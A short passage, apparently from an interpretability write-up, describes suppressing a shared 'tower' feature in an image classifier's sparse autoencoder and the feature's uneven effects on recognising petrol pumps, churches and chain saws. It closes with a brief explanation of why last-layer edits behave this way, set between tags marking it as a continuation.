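A feature shared between classes is a better test because no single output corresponds to it. Flovik found a tower feature that was active on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but had little effect on its recognition of churches, probably because the model can also recognise them by details such as stained glass. The suppression also slightly improved accuracy on chain saws, which the feature's name gives no reason to expect.

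The method probably works here because the last layer's weights act directly on the activations that the SAE was trained to reconstruct. An edit to an inner layer of a language model or image generator goes through many more steps before it reaches the output.
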